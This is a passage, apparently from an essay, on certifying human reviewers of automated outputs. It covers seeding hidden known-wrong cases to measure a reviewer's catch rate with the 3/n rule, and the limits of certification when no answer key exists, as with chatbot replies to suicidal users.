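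The tester would also need a study of many reviewers to find out whether reviewing this kind of output works at all, as black-box studies do for fingerprint comparison. The certificate would then show that one person can apply the method.

Testing a reviewer on enough cases is demanding but feasible. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a reviewer who rejects 29 out of 29 wrong outputs has shown, with 95% confidence, that her catch rate is above 90%. A hospital could hide one old case with a known wrong output among her cases each workday and reach 29 in about six weeks, as long as it removed each one before anyone acted on it. PCAST recommends a similar use of hidden samples in crime laboratories. The hospital could measure her false rejections the same way, using old cases with correct outputs.

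No such certificate is possible when nobody can establish which outputs are correct. An examiner testing people who review a chatbot's replies to suicidal users could use a panel's verdicts as the answer key, but the certificate would then show only that its holder agrees with the panel. A candidate who shared C's standards would fail an exam that A had marked.
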